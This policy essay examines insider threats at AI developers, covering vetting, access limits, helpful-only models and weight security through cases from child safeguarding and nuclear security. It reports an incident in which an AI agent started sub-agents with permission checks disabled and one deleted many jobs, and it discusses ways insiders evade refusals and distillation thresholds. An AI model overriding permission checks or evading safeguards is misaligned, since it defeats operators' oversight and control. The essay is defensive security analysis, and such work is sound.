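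A window in a door helps protect a child from an adult in the room only if people pass often enough for the adult to worry about being seen. Those people must be able to tell at a glance that something is wrong, and be willing to act. The adult must also be unable to cover the glass or take the child elsewhere, a condition that often fails, since most of the abuse in the 43 case files happened off the premises.

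An AI company that wants similar protection for staff sessions with a helpful-only model could let members of a team open one another's sessions at any time, without the user knowing when, just as anyone in the corridor can look through the glass. A glass wall around the office would be useless, because a passer-by would see only someone typing. The company can also prevent users from turning the feature off, since doing so would be equivalent to covering the glass. If the model runs only on the company's own machines, taking the activity elsewhere is harder than in a school.

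Recognising a problem is much harder in an AI session than in a classroom. Almost any adult can tell that a teacher should not be touching a pupil, but an engineer who reads a colleague's session about software flaws may not know whether she is preparing a repair or an attack. The company could require users to state a purpose at the start of each session, so that colleagues can compare the requests with it. Colleagues still might not speak up, since people in a small research team are often friends. Unlike a classroom window, a visible session can also spread dangerous knowledge. If a session concerns pathogens, the company might have to restrict viewing to a few specialists.

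The window therefore works here only in a changed form and only against some insiders. It should discourage an engineer tempted to break into a former partner's messages, because he would have to explain himself to his teammates. It is less likely to deter a trained agent, who would write down a plausible purpose and keep his requests close to it.

The answers are only as reliable as the account of the mechanism, which in safeguarding usually comes from case files and interviews with offenders rather than trials. Martin and Mercer are more willing to borrow methods from other fields. They focus mainly on AI systems that themselves act as insiders, and they think methods developed for human employees may work on such systems by analogy, even where the behaviour has very different causes. That is a sensible way to find ideas worth trying, but a company that intends to rely on a control needs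 to know why it works, or it will not notice when that reason no longer applies.

### Are nuclear sites, laboratories and banks better models?

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for models for AI developers in seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a successful regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, firms complied less and left more gaps.

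Nuclear security comes closest to AI in its stakes and adversaries. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The field has long used layered defences, so a thief who defeats one barrier still faces others. But some of its safeguards depend on staff being able to weigh the material and detectors being able to pick it up at the gate. These checks don't work on a model's answer, which an employee can memorise.

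Even the physical checks are less reliable than they look. Bunn and Sagan cite tests in which researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tried, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections revealing it. Bunn also visited a Russian institute that switched off the more sensitive of its two radiation detectors every Thursday because work next door kept triggering it. Any insider there would have known which day to choose. An AI company that suspends its monitoring whenever the monitoring slows a big training run would create the same kind of opening.

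Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens also resemble AI developers in that their experts cannot do useful work without access to the hazard. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, infecting at least 22 people and killing five. Bunn and Sagan think the best available evidence points to Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. He seems to have wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax and in his own vaccine work, without intending to kill anyone. Screening for sympathy with terrorists would not have found him. A researcher who staged an AI disaster to prove that the danger was real would be just as hard to spot.

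Banks resemble AI companies more in their everyday work, since their staff also act through computers that keep records. But misusing a model doesn't leave a gap in the accounts the way stealing money does. The Northern Bank robbery also shows that requiring two people to act together gives little protection against someone willing to coerce both.

These fields offer better guidance than safeguarding does on catastrophic acts and state-backed insiders, but the evidence for their methods is not much stronger. Martin and Mercer write that many practices for managing human insiders have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence", and they call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy". Martin's doubts carry some weight because he once headed the British government body that advises on protective security. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* is more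 positive. It draws on 35 years of social science, including work at an American defence research centre, and reports progress on some types of threat, though it also finds significant gaps.

In their 2014 guide, Bunn and Sagan picked cases because security had failed, so the cases cannot show how often a measure succeeds. They also had no shared record of incidents to draw on. They note that nuclear operators routinely exchange reports of safety accidents, but had no comparable system for security at the time.

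Safeguarding failures have a fuller public record than security failures. Safeguarding inquiries have taken evidence from victims, perpetrators and managers about what people knew and when, and have published much of it, whereas security organisations tend to keep their failures secret. The failures that are public in both fields can be very similar. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had alarmed his colleagues for years. The army kept detailed files on its officers only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved, and Hasan's superiors knew that his transfer would soon rid them of the problem. Schools and churches lost track of warnings in much the same way. These fields have little else in common, so the failure probably comes from how large organisations work, and AI companies should expect it too.

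The research on abuse also helps to explain why colleagues do not believe an accusation. Bunn and Sagan warn of the halo effect, in which people assume that someone they like is trustworthy. Loyalty to the institution can have a similar effect even when nobody knows the accused. Harper and Perkins describe a 2016 experiment by Minto and colleagues, in which Christians were more sceptical than non-Christians of an allegation of past abuse by a Catholic priest. Among Catholics, those who identified most strongly with their faith were the most sceptical, and greater certainty about the priest's guilt did not weaken the effect. Working at an AI company is different from belonging to a religion, but some people join because they believe in the company's mission. *The Foundations of Abuse*, an assessment by the British child-protection agency CEOP, found that intense loyalty to an institution's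 mission can stop staff from reporting concerns.

Nuclear sites and banks mostly protect things they own, whereas in safeguarding the victim is often someone whose complaint would embarrass the organisation. This gives its leaders a reason to keep quiet. An Irish inquiry quoted by Harper and Perkins found that religious orders generally reported lay people who had abused children to the police, but dealt internally with members who had done so. An AI company that discovered its best researcher had been spying on a stranger would face a similar temptation to keep quiet.

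## Vetting: what checks on people can and cannot find

Vetting means examining a person's identity, history and conduct to decide how far to trust them. Many organisations do it only once, before hiring, when they look for criminal convictions, speak to referees and confirm qualifications. These checks can find only what a person has already done and somebody has recorded. They also depend on previous employers disclosing misconduct. Some organisations repeat the checks during employment and consider anything new, such as a complaint, a criminal charge or a sudden debt. This continuing review can catch later changes, but it costs more and intrudes further into employees' lives.

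### Criminal-record checks

People who work with children in Australia generally need a clearance called a Working with Children Check. According to Bravehearts' *Working with Children Checks* (2025), a briefing from an Australian child-protection charity, the check flags only people with a relevant criminal or disciplinary record. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which only one of 21 people convicted of sexual offences against children in institutions had a previous conviction. They also cite an estimate that as few as 1 per cent of new offenders may have a criminal record.

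These numbers probably understate how well the checks work. Employers that check records turn away some applicants with convictions, and others never apply, so neither group appears in a study of people who abused children at work. In Wortley and Smallbone's broader sample, nearly two-thirds had an earlier conviction of some kind, so record checks may well keep some dangerous people out. But a clean result is weak evidence that someone is safe, and Kaufman and colleagues warn that it can give an organisation a false sense of security.

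*Evaluations of pre-employment screening practices for child-related work* (South, Shlonsky and Mildon, 2015), a review for Australia's Royal Commission, found 25 relevant evaluations among 1,650 papers. Most of the 25 were surveys or studies of past cases, and none rigorously tested whether screening lowers the rate of abuse. Two examined tools meant to predict which applicants would commit sexual offences, and both concluded that the tools were neither effective enough nor ethically feasible.

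Only one of the 25 tried to measure what record checks add to other screening. In this American survey from the 1990s, some organisations only interviewed applicants, contacted past employers and confirmed education. They were almost as likely to identify unsuitable applicants, and to have valid reports of abuse, as organisations that also checked criminal records. The organisations reported their own results, and South and colleagues could not obtain the full study, so the survey is weak evidence for dropping record checks.

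Many of the failures in the 25 evaluations were mundane. One convicted sex offender took the identity of a qualified teacher and got jobs at two schools. Another applicant, a registered sex offender, answered "yes" when a form asked whether he had a conviction for a dangerous crime against children. The school hired him, and there is no evidence that anyone asked him about his answer. Police later arrested him for sexually abusing a pupil.

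### Staff who leave quietly

Criminal records also omit misconduct that an employer dealt with privately. An Irish inquiry cited by South and colleagues found that religious authorities responded to evidence of sexual abuse by transferring the offender, who in many instances was then free to abuse again. Some offenders left their orders and continued as lay teachers. Similarly, a company can let a suspected employee resign with a neutral reference, avoiding a dispute and perhaps a scandal.

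Apart from record checks, the 25 evaluations most often recommended a thorough reference check, in which the new employer asks previous employers directly about any concerns. An AI company could ask whether an applicant had ever misused access to data or systems, or had left during an investigation. Some former employers will refuse to answer for fear of being sued, and a refusal should not count against the applicant. The company can also ask applicants to explain gaps in their employment history.

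Even a government screening authority can have incomplete information. According to the Victorian Government's *Overhaul the Working with Children Check and Reportable Conduct schemes*, part of an August 2025 review of childcare safety, the Australian state's authority at the time had to clear any applicant who had no charge, conviction or formal finding against them, even if police were investigating them or several people had made unsubstantiated complaints. If the authority later withdrew a clearance, it told only those employers the holder had registered with it.

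The reviewers said the authority should consider credible but unproven information, and they called for a national database to monitor clearance holders in real time. But they also warned that, however hard the state tries to keep predators out, "some will get through" (AAP, *No silver bullet review calls for childcare shake up*).

### Three insiders among 3,000 staff

Suppose an AI company has 3,000 staff, three of whom would misuse their access. Its vetting process flags 80 per cent of people who would misuse access and 5 per cent of those who would not, which is probably more accurate than a real process would be, given how poorly prediction has worked elsewhere. On average, it will flag 2.4 of the three and about 150 of the others, and the security team cannot use the flags alone to tell which are which.

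A flagged employee has a 1.6 per cent chance of being a real case (2.4 divided by about 152), compared with 0.1 per cent for an employee picked at random. The flag is therefore informative, but more than 98 per cent of flagged people are innocent. For half the flags to be correct, the process could flag only about one in 1,250 innocent employees.

If the company dismissed everyone it had flagged, it would lose 5 per cent of its staff, nearly all of them innocent. There would still be almost an even chance that at least one of the three remained, assuming that the process catches or misses each of them independently. The company therefore cannot exempt unflagged employees from its other controls.

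A flag should therefore lead to steps that do little damage if it is wrong. A manager could ask the employee about a discrepancy, or the company could delay access to its most dangerous models until someone has resolved the question. A second check of the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged employees, would shorten the list to about two real cases and seven or eight false ones, but only if it used different information. If the same foreign trip triggers both checks, they will flag the same innocent people.

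The company should also keep flags confidential and let people respond to them, because an unfounded accusation of disloyalty is the kind of bad experience at work that tends to precede sabotage.

### The Twitter employees

In November 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. They also charged an alleged go-between, Ahmed Almutairi. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, Saudi officials persuaded the two employees to look up the email addresses, phone numbers and other private details of the regime's critics.

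According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), Twitter hired Abouammo in 2013 to work with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, the future crown prince. That December, in London, Binasaker gave him a watch that Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed an anonymous Twitter account that accused the royal family of corruption. Abouammo then repeatedly used an internal Twitter tool to view the account's private details. In February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name.

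A check on Abouammo in 2013 could not have found an arrangement that began more than a year later. Continuing review might have found it, but not easily. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, Twitter required staff to disclose conflicts of interest and report gifts from people who did business with the company. Such a rule depends on the honesty of the person it is meant to catch, and a review of Abouammo's finances could easily have missed a foreign account in a relative's name.

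Abouammo told the FBI that he left Twitter partly because of "mounting pressure" from Saudi contacts. He had reasons to present himself favourably, but some insiders probably do want to escape such pressure. Delaney and colleagues suggest that AI developers give employees a confidential way to report that someone is targeting them. An employee under pressure is more likely to use it if asking for help does not automatically end their career.

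A jury convicted Abouammo on six counts in 2022 and acquitted him on five. The trial judge found a significant amount of circumstantial evidence that he had passed on the information, but no direct evidence, and sentenced him to 42 months in prison. The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing, and he left prison in June 2025. Raymond (2026), in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, reports that the Supreme Court later overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his other convictions.

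Alzabarah repeatedly opened the same critic's account after meeting Binasaker in May 2015. According to the charges, he left the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and resigned by email on the way. He then got a job at a foundation named after Mohammed bin Salman. When prosecutors announced the charges, they believed that he and Almutairi were both in Saudi Arabia. No court has tested the allegations against either man.

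The scheme's participants accessed data from more than 6,000 accounts, according to Justice Department figures in Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that the Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, an aid worker, over a satirical Twitter account. The brother has since disappeared. It is unclear from the appeals court's summary whether his details came from Twitter's staff.

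### Bruce Ivins's clearance

The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 were sent by Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the army's laboratory for about two decades and had clearance to handle the bacteria. On its account, genetic tests linked the spores to a flask in his charge, and he had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night before the mailings. He had a history of psychiatric illness, and more than a year before the attacks he had described his own paranoia in an email. A panel of experts later concluded that his psychiatric records held enough to disqualify him from a clearance, had the people responsible followed them up.

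The case against Ivins is open to serious doubt. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has weighed the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Some of his former colleagues did not believe that he could have prepared the spores unnoticed. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the Justice Department cleared in 2008 after agreeing to a settlement worth $5.8 million.

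If the FBI was right about Ivins, the army kept trusting him for years while nobody with authority over his access had read the files containing evidence of his deterioration. If the FBI was wrong, his case shows how incriminating a psychiatric history can look once investigators have a suspect. Most people with depression or paranoia never harm anyone. If an employer withdraws access from everyone who seeks treatment, staff will learn to hide their illness and go without help, and continuing review will become less useful.

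### What AI developers and the EU Code ask for

AI companies acknowledge the danger from insiders but disclose little about how they vet people. OpenAI's safety framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, calls for safeguards that withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". ASL-3, one of Anthropic's security standards, does not cover sophisticated insiders whom the company cannot yet stop.

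The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to protect against insider threats. The measures it lists include background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased model weights. This wording covers theft and tampering better than misuse, since a contractor can do harm with a helpful-only model without access to its weights. Including contractors is sensible, given the weakness Anthropic admitted in its vendors' hiring.

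Delaney and colleagues want developers to give regulators a summary of their background checks for high-risk roles. They also ask for a list of security violations, malicious or not, and an account of how the company handles employees whose behaviour causes concern. They recommend submitting this information confidentially, because a published description could help an insider avoid detection.

One of their indicators of safety, a low number of flagged employees under thorough vetting, needs care. The process in the example above would flag about 150 people at a company with three bad insiders, and nearly as many at a company with none. A company could also report a low number because it had stopped looking.

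### Privacy, nationality and the loss of researchers

The checks most likely to reveal a foreign agent are also the most intrusive, because they cover a person's money, relationships and contacts abroad. Even ordinary record checks raise questions of fairness. South and colleagues report concerns that sharing information about served, pardoned or quashed convictions infringes people's rights to privacy and rehabilitation.

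Using unproven information makes the problem worse. The Victorian reviewers recommended it, and also wanted to replace appeals to an independent tribunal with an internal review by child-safety specialists. Specialists may well judge risk better than a general tribunal, but under these changes a person could lose their livelihood over an unproven allegation without any outside body hearing their side. An AI company can usually take the gentler step of withholding one kind of access while letting the employee keep the job. It should still explain the decision and let someone outside the employee's own management reconsider it.

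Companies can ask everyone in a sensitive role about foreign pressure, financial ties and family at risk, regardless of citizenship. Some people would also keep citizens of rival states away from sensitive models, because foreign governments can threaten relatives who live within their reach. But a rule based on nationality would have cleared both Abouammo and Ivins, who were American citizens. It would also bar many people who pose no threat, and American law restricts employment discrimination by national origin.

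Developers also fear losing researchers, who can often choose between several employers. Slightly reassuring evidence comes from child-related work, where people involved in recruitment told evaluators that criminal-record checks did not put off qualified applicants. However, this was only their impression, and a record check is much less demanding than an interview about debts and friendships. Foreign researchers might find such an interview especially unwelcome, even if everyone is interviewed.

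Kaufman and colleagues report that child protection experts advise organisations to screen more intensively for riskier settings and for jobs with more autonomy. An AI company could adopt this sensible compromise by reserving its deepest vetting for people who can use helpful-only models, change the monitoring or copy model weights, and keeping checks on everyone else fairly light. This would spare most researchers the deepest vetting, as long as only a few people have those kinds of access. If thousands of people can open a helpful-only model, the company has to either vet them all deeply or leave most of them unvetted.

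## Access limits

A company can keep the number of people with dangerous access small by giving each person only the access their current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. This is called the principle of least privilege. Need-to-know is an older rule for handling secrets. A clearance makes someone eligible to see secret material, but they may open a particular file only if their work requires it. Need-to-know covers what people can read, while least privilege also covers what they can do, such as delete a record or retrain a model.

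A sports club can protect children by banning private messages and lifts home from coaches. The coaches can still train the players, and lose only the kinds of contact that coaching doesn't require. While the club mostly removes privacy, an AI company can often remove access altogether, because most of its engineers never need a model that will help with a pathogen. Some red-teamers do need one, just as foster parents need to be alone with a child, so the company has to limit the time and purpose of their access and monitor their sessions.

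In the earlier example, three of a company's 3,000 staff would misuse their access. If everyone can open a helpful-only model, all three can. If only 60 people can, and the three are scattered at random among the staff, the chance that at least one of them has access is about 6 per cent. The real reduction would be smaller, because a foreign agent would try to get one of those 60 jobs. But a jealous or curious employee tends to use whatever access he already has, and under this rule that probably wouldn't include the model.

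### Asking the model questions

Most employees of an AI company use its models for ordinary work, so a limit based on role would exclude few of them. A malicious employee gains access to the model's capabilities, sometimes weeks before the public does. The most useful limit is for the model to refuse the same requests from staff that it would refuse from customers, unless their work requires an exemption.

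Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether their models reliably refuse clearly harmful instructions, even from authorised internal users. They also ask for the results of tests in which someone plays an insider and tries to extract weapons information or turn off safety features. Such tests matter because an engineer, unlike a customer, may know how the filters work and which phrasings have got past them before. Refusals will therefore stop casual misuse more reliably than expert misuse, though an expert who has to try many phrasings leaves a trail of suspicious requests.

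A company can also limit how people interact with a model. On the platforms where Anthropic's filters failed to run, the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, according to The Next Web. Some of their work must have required that, but a contractor who only compares pairs of answers could do so on a screen with nowhere to type a question.

Limits on volume can hinder misuse that takes many queries, such as distillation, but they won't stop someone who wants a single answer about a virus. Distillation means training another model on a model's answers, which can copy its abilities without touching its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic thinks a successful distillation attack takes roughly 10,000 transcripts or more. An employee limited to 200 a day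 could collect that many in 50 days, so the company needs to watch the running total as well as the daily one.

Many employees now give the model tasks, and the model may be able to do anything its user can. The same commentary describes an accident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this because its monitoring did not cover that employee's use.

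Nobody intended harm by the bypass, but a malicious employee could have used the same method. An agent should receive only the permissions its task requires, even when the person who starts it has more. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) adds that the company was building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections. A control against accidents may be only a warning that the user can dismiss, which would do little to stop someone acting on purpose.

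### Using a helpful-only version

An insider with access to a helpful-only model needs no skill at getting round refusals. Access should be tied to a named project and expire with it, rather than be tied to a role, because a role can last for years when the test that justified the access takes a fortnight. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access to the most advanced internal systems, based on necessity and possibly on security clearance. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers tell regulators how many employees and contractors can use versions with reduced filters, so that regulators can quickly see whether "restricted" access means 40 people or 4,000.

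A company can also lift refusals for one subject at a time. A red-teamer assigned to computer intrusion would still get a refusal if she asked about pathogens. This is fairly easy where a separate filter produces the refusals, because the developer can switch it off for that subject alone. It is harder where the refusals come from the model's training. In a running log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a similar plan from October 2024 to adjust safeguards for outside partners according to their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work.

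Helpful-only models are one kind of dangerous internal model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also lists "model organisms", which developers train to cheat or deceive so that researchers can study the behaviour, and models given extra training on material such as biological data to show how dangerous a released model could become. A version made for a small research project may never go through the tests that would show it needs better protection. The newsletter recommends that developers keep an inventory of all their internal models and sort them by risk. Without one, a company can restrict its main helpful-only model but overlook a copy made by a research team.

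Organisations can also limit a new model to a small group at first. According to thezvi, Anthropic first used Model 2, which it does not plan to release, in parts of the company with better controls.

### Retraining the model or changing its instructions

Anyone who can retrain a model can make their own helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, so restricting the official one achieves little if hundreds of people can retrain. They can also train a model to do something harmful and pass it on to colleagues who trust it. Retraining is best limited by purpose, so a researcher would get permission for a particular training job, on a named model with named data. The company would treat the result as helpful-only until someone had checked that it still refused harmful requests. Researchers could still experiment freely with small, weak models.

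Changing the model's standing instructions takes little skill and can affect everyone who uses it. Few people need this access, and they seldom need it for long. An engineer could get it for the hour a change takes, with a second person's approval. Settings that turn off filters or record-keeping need the same protection as the instructions, because one wrong setting can disable the model's refusals for thousands of people.

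### Reaching the weights

An insider who copies the weights can use the model without any of the organisation's limits, but almost no one needs to handle the weights directly. In 2024, Anthropic said it planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and to remove persistent, high-privilege access. Anyone who still needed direct access would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. They would then get temporary access with the fewest possible permissions.

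Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data, including accounts used by programs, and had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Its August risk report lists ten controls on weights, including device authorisation and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell which controls have known weaknesses.

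One of the ten, a cap on outgoing data, protects weights far better than it prevents misuse. If a model's weights filled a terabyte and the cap were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take more than 11 days, but copying out a set of laboratory instructions would take less than a second. Delaney and colleagues would also apply access controls to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company might otherwise leave in a neglected archive.

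### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divides insiders by their access to model weights. Insiders are "sophisticated" if they have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, and "basic" otherwise. The categories do not depend on skill, so a careless engineer who can request access counts as sophisticated, while a trained foreign agent in the marketing department counts as basic. The definitions could be read either way for employees of cloud companies, who may be able to physically reach the machines but have no authority to use the weights.

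The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's control from the scope of the ASL-3 security standard. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It repeated in February 2026 that sophisticated insiders were out of scope, and it kept the exclusion in its August report. It also said in August that no leading developer currently meets the higher bar.

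The exclusion is openly stated, but the division of people behind it, like the EU Code's measure on background checks, is better suited to preventing theft than misuse. To prevent misuse, a company would do better to classify people by which model refusals they can avoid and which systems their models can access.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, recommends that all AI developers should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. That argument has to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products. Anthropic expects the argument to require an internal usage policy, with controls strong enough to stop anyone from evading it, "up to and including the company's CEO".

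This recommendation applies only once AI can automate research, or dramatically speed it up, in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its firmer plan for that stage is to collect records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by staff. That would help catch insiders but wouldn't reduce their access.

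Other developers' published frameworks contain less about restricting their own staff. The passage on internal use that Delaney and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind's framework concerns models that undermine human control. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached its "Critical" threshold or seems likely to, whether or not the company releases it. This requirement should have covered GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter objects that the framework gives little detail about the extra safeguards, and that some risky internal models may fall below the threshold or never be tested.

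### RAND's security levels

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights, and developers and their critics still use it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the definitions of the top three:

- Level 3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates or insider threats.
- Level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks.
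- Level 5 could plausibly stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3, which is easily confused with it, excludes the insiders closest to the weights. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies apply level 4 first to internal models riskier than anything they sell. This would spare most employees the inconvenience and let companies learn what it is like to work under the stricter rules.

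The scale measures resistance to attackers who want to take the weights. A company could reach level 5 and still let every employee use a helpful-only model without supervision, so its level is a poor measure of how well it prevents misuse.

### OpenAI's shared code repository

In November 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been warning about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relies on five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and that some were left thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

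The main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. The staff who complained argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily.

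OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection, including against insiders. It said much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict access controls. According to the company, the shared repository doesn't contain all its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. One of the five sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

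The sources are anonymous, and former employees may have grievances. But in its reply, OpenAI disputed only how much the shared repository contained, not that people could read about projects unrelated to their jobs. Two people also said that the senior executive Thibault Sottiaux recently took charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said that in August Sottiaux had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. Companies do not usually move that many engineers to fix a minor problem, although the figure comes from only one source.

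### When an AI assistant can search everything

Shared repositories let engineers reuse one another's work and fix a fault everywhere at once. OpenAI's was also dense and complicated, which may have deterred some would-be attackers, AsiaOne reports. However, AI agents can now sift through that much material.

An employee who has permission to open 500,000 documents and can read 50 a day would need 40 working years to read them all. To narrow his search, he would have to know which project to look at and what terms its engineers used, and he would probably have to ask someone, who might wonder why he wanted to know. The effort of searching therefore limited what he could learn, even though his permission was very broad. An AI assistant with the same permission can search everything in minutes, explain the jargon and combine fragments from different teams, without any colleague learning what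 he asked.

A court filing alleges a search of this kind at OpenAI. According to the filing, the engineer whom prosecutors charged in October 2026 with planting a recording device also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He allegedly wanted to know which officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

The usual remedy is to limit the assistant to the permissions of the person using it, so that it cannot reveal a file that person couldn't open. This prevents the leak Debevoise warned about, in which a chatbot reveals one department's secrets to another, but it doesn't fix permissions that were already too broad. A company should therefore narrow those permissions before it connects the assistant, starting with material that was protected only by being hard to find.

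Even with careful permissions, harmless documents can together reveal something sensitive. A travel booking, a catering order and a list of meeting rooms might show where an executive will be on Thursday. File permissions won't prevent this inference, because no single file is secret. The company can keep certain collections, such as travel records, out of the assistant's reach, but this makes the assistant less useful to the people who arrange the travel.

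### What the limits cost

Tighter access limits take time to build and slow people down afterwards. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so intense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Anthropic's experience gives some idea of the disruption. In early April 2026, it began a company-wide effort, moving about 150 product engineers and some researchers to security, reliability and privacy, and pausing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. The effort covered much more than access limits, so the limits account for only part of the disruption. Still, it suggests that a company can catch up on neglected security in months without stopping its research.

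The daily friction of access limits may matter more, because it changes how people behave. If a request for access takes two days and borrowing a colleague's login takes a minute, some people will borrow the login. The company is then less secure than before, because its records attribute actions to the wrong person. Hardware keys make sharing harder, but a quick official route removes most of the reason for it. Low-risk requests could be approved automatically, with a stated reason and an expiry date, leaving reviewers free for the dangerous ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also advises companies to survey staff before tightening the rules and regularly afterwards, because people will resist an architecture that doesn't take them into account.

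Exceptions are just as likely to weaken the limits. The failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms came from a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the recording of flagged requests, so reviewers received nothing that looked wrong. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since said that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. The old instructions that let agents skip permission checks were a similar leftover.

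Each exception needs an owner and an end date, after which the normal limit returns unless someone renews the exception. A setting that lets the model answer requests it would normally refuse should never also turn off logging. Engineers may want both for a quick test, but a company most needs to know what people are asking when the filter is off, even if it is off for a good reason.

### Moving to personal devices and accounts

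Much of the abuse in the 43 barring files happened off the institution's premises, and employees can likewise move to a personal laptop or a private chatbot account. Whether this defeats access limits depends on what they take with them. An engineer who switches from the company's helpful-only model to a public one may still do harm, but he loses the extra capability his job gave him.

Using a private AI account to get around company restrictions is worse when it involves company data. An analyst who pastes customer records into a private account avoids both the refusals of her employer's AI tool and its logs. Companies can prevent the easiest forms of this by allowing access to sensitive systems only from company devices and blocking uploads from those devices to private accounts. Neither measure stops someone from photographing the screen, though this would be slow for 6,000 records. Strict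 rules can also lead honest employees to use private accounts. If the approved assistant refuses half of an employee's legitimate questions, she may start using her own. A company that sees this happening should probably loosen its rules as well as enforce them.

Limits can also push a determined insider to seek access another way. Anthropic argues that as developers close off other ways of getting a model's unrestricted help, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive, so a company that tightens limits on the use of its models should also protect the weights better. The insider may instead ask a colleague who still has access to run a few requests for him. She may agree without thinking about it, but she will then know what he asked for.

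## Two-person rules

A two-person rule requires at least two people to carry out, approve or witness a sensitive act, so that an insider needs a colleague's help and has to let the colleague see some of what he is doing. Bank vaults, hospital wards and scout troops all have such rules, but the rules work by different mechanisms, so a study of nurses may be little help in judging a rule for vaults.

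### Joint action, prior approval and witnesses

Joint action means that two people must act together. If two managers each hold the key to one of a vault's two locks, neither can open it alone, and neither has to judge whether the other has a good reason to open it. The arrangement fails if one person gets both keys, or if the two cooperate, whether willingly or, as at the Northern Bank, under duress.

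Software can also enforce a two-person rule. A secret number can be represented as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each of three employees given a different point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the number. One employee alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A company could encrypt a model's weights with a key split this way, using a version of the method suited to very large whole numbers. The protection ends once two employees have reassembled the key, because whoever controls the machine at that moment can copy it.

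Under prior approval, one person proposes an action and another decides whether to allow it. For example, an engineer writes a change to a model's standing instructions, a colleague reads it, and the change takes effect only if she agrees. She has to understand the change and feel free to refuse it, even if the engineer is senior to her. The system should cancel her approval if anyone alters the text afterwards, so that the change that takes effect is the one she read.

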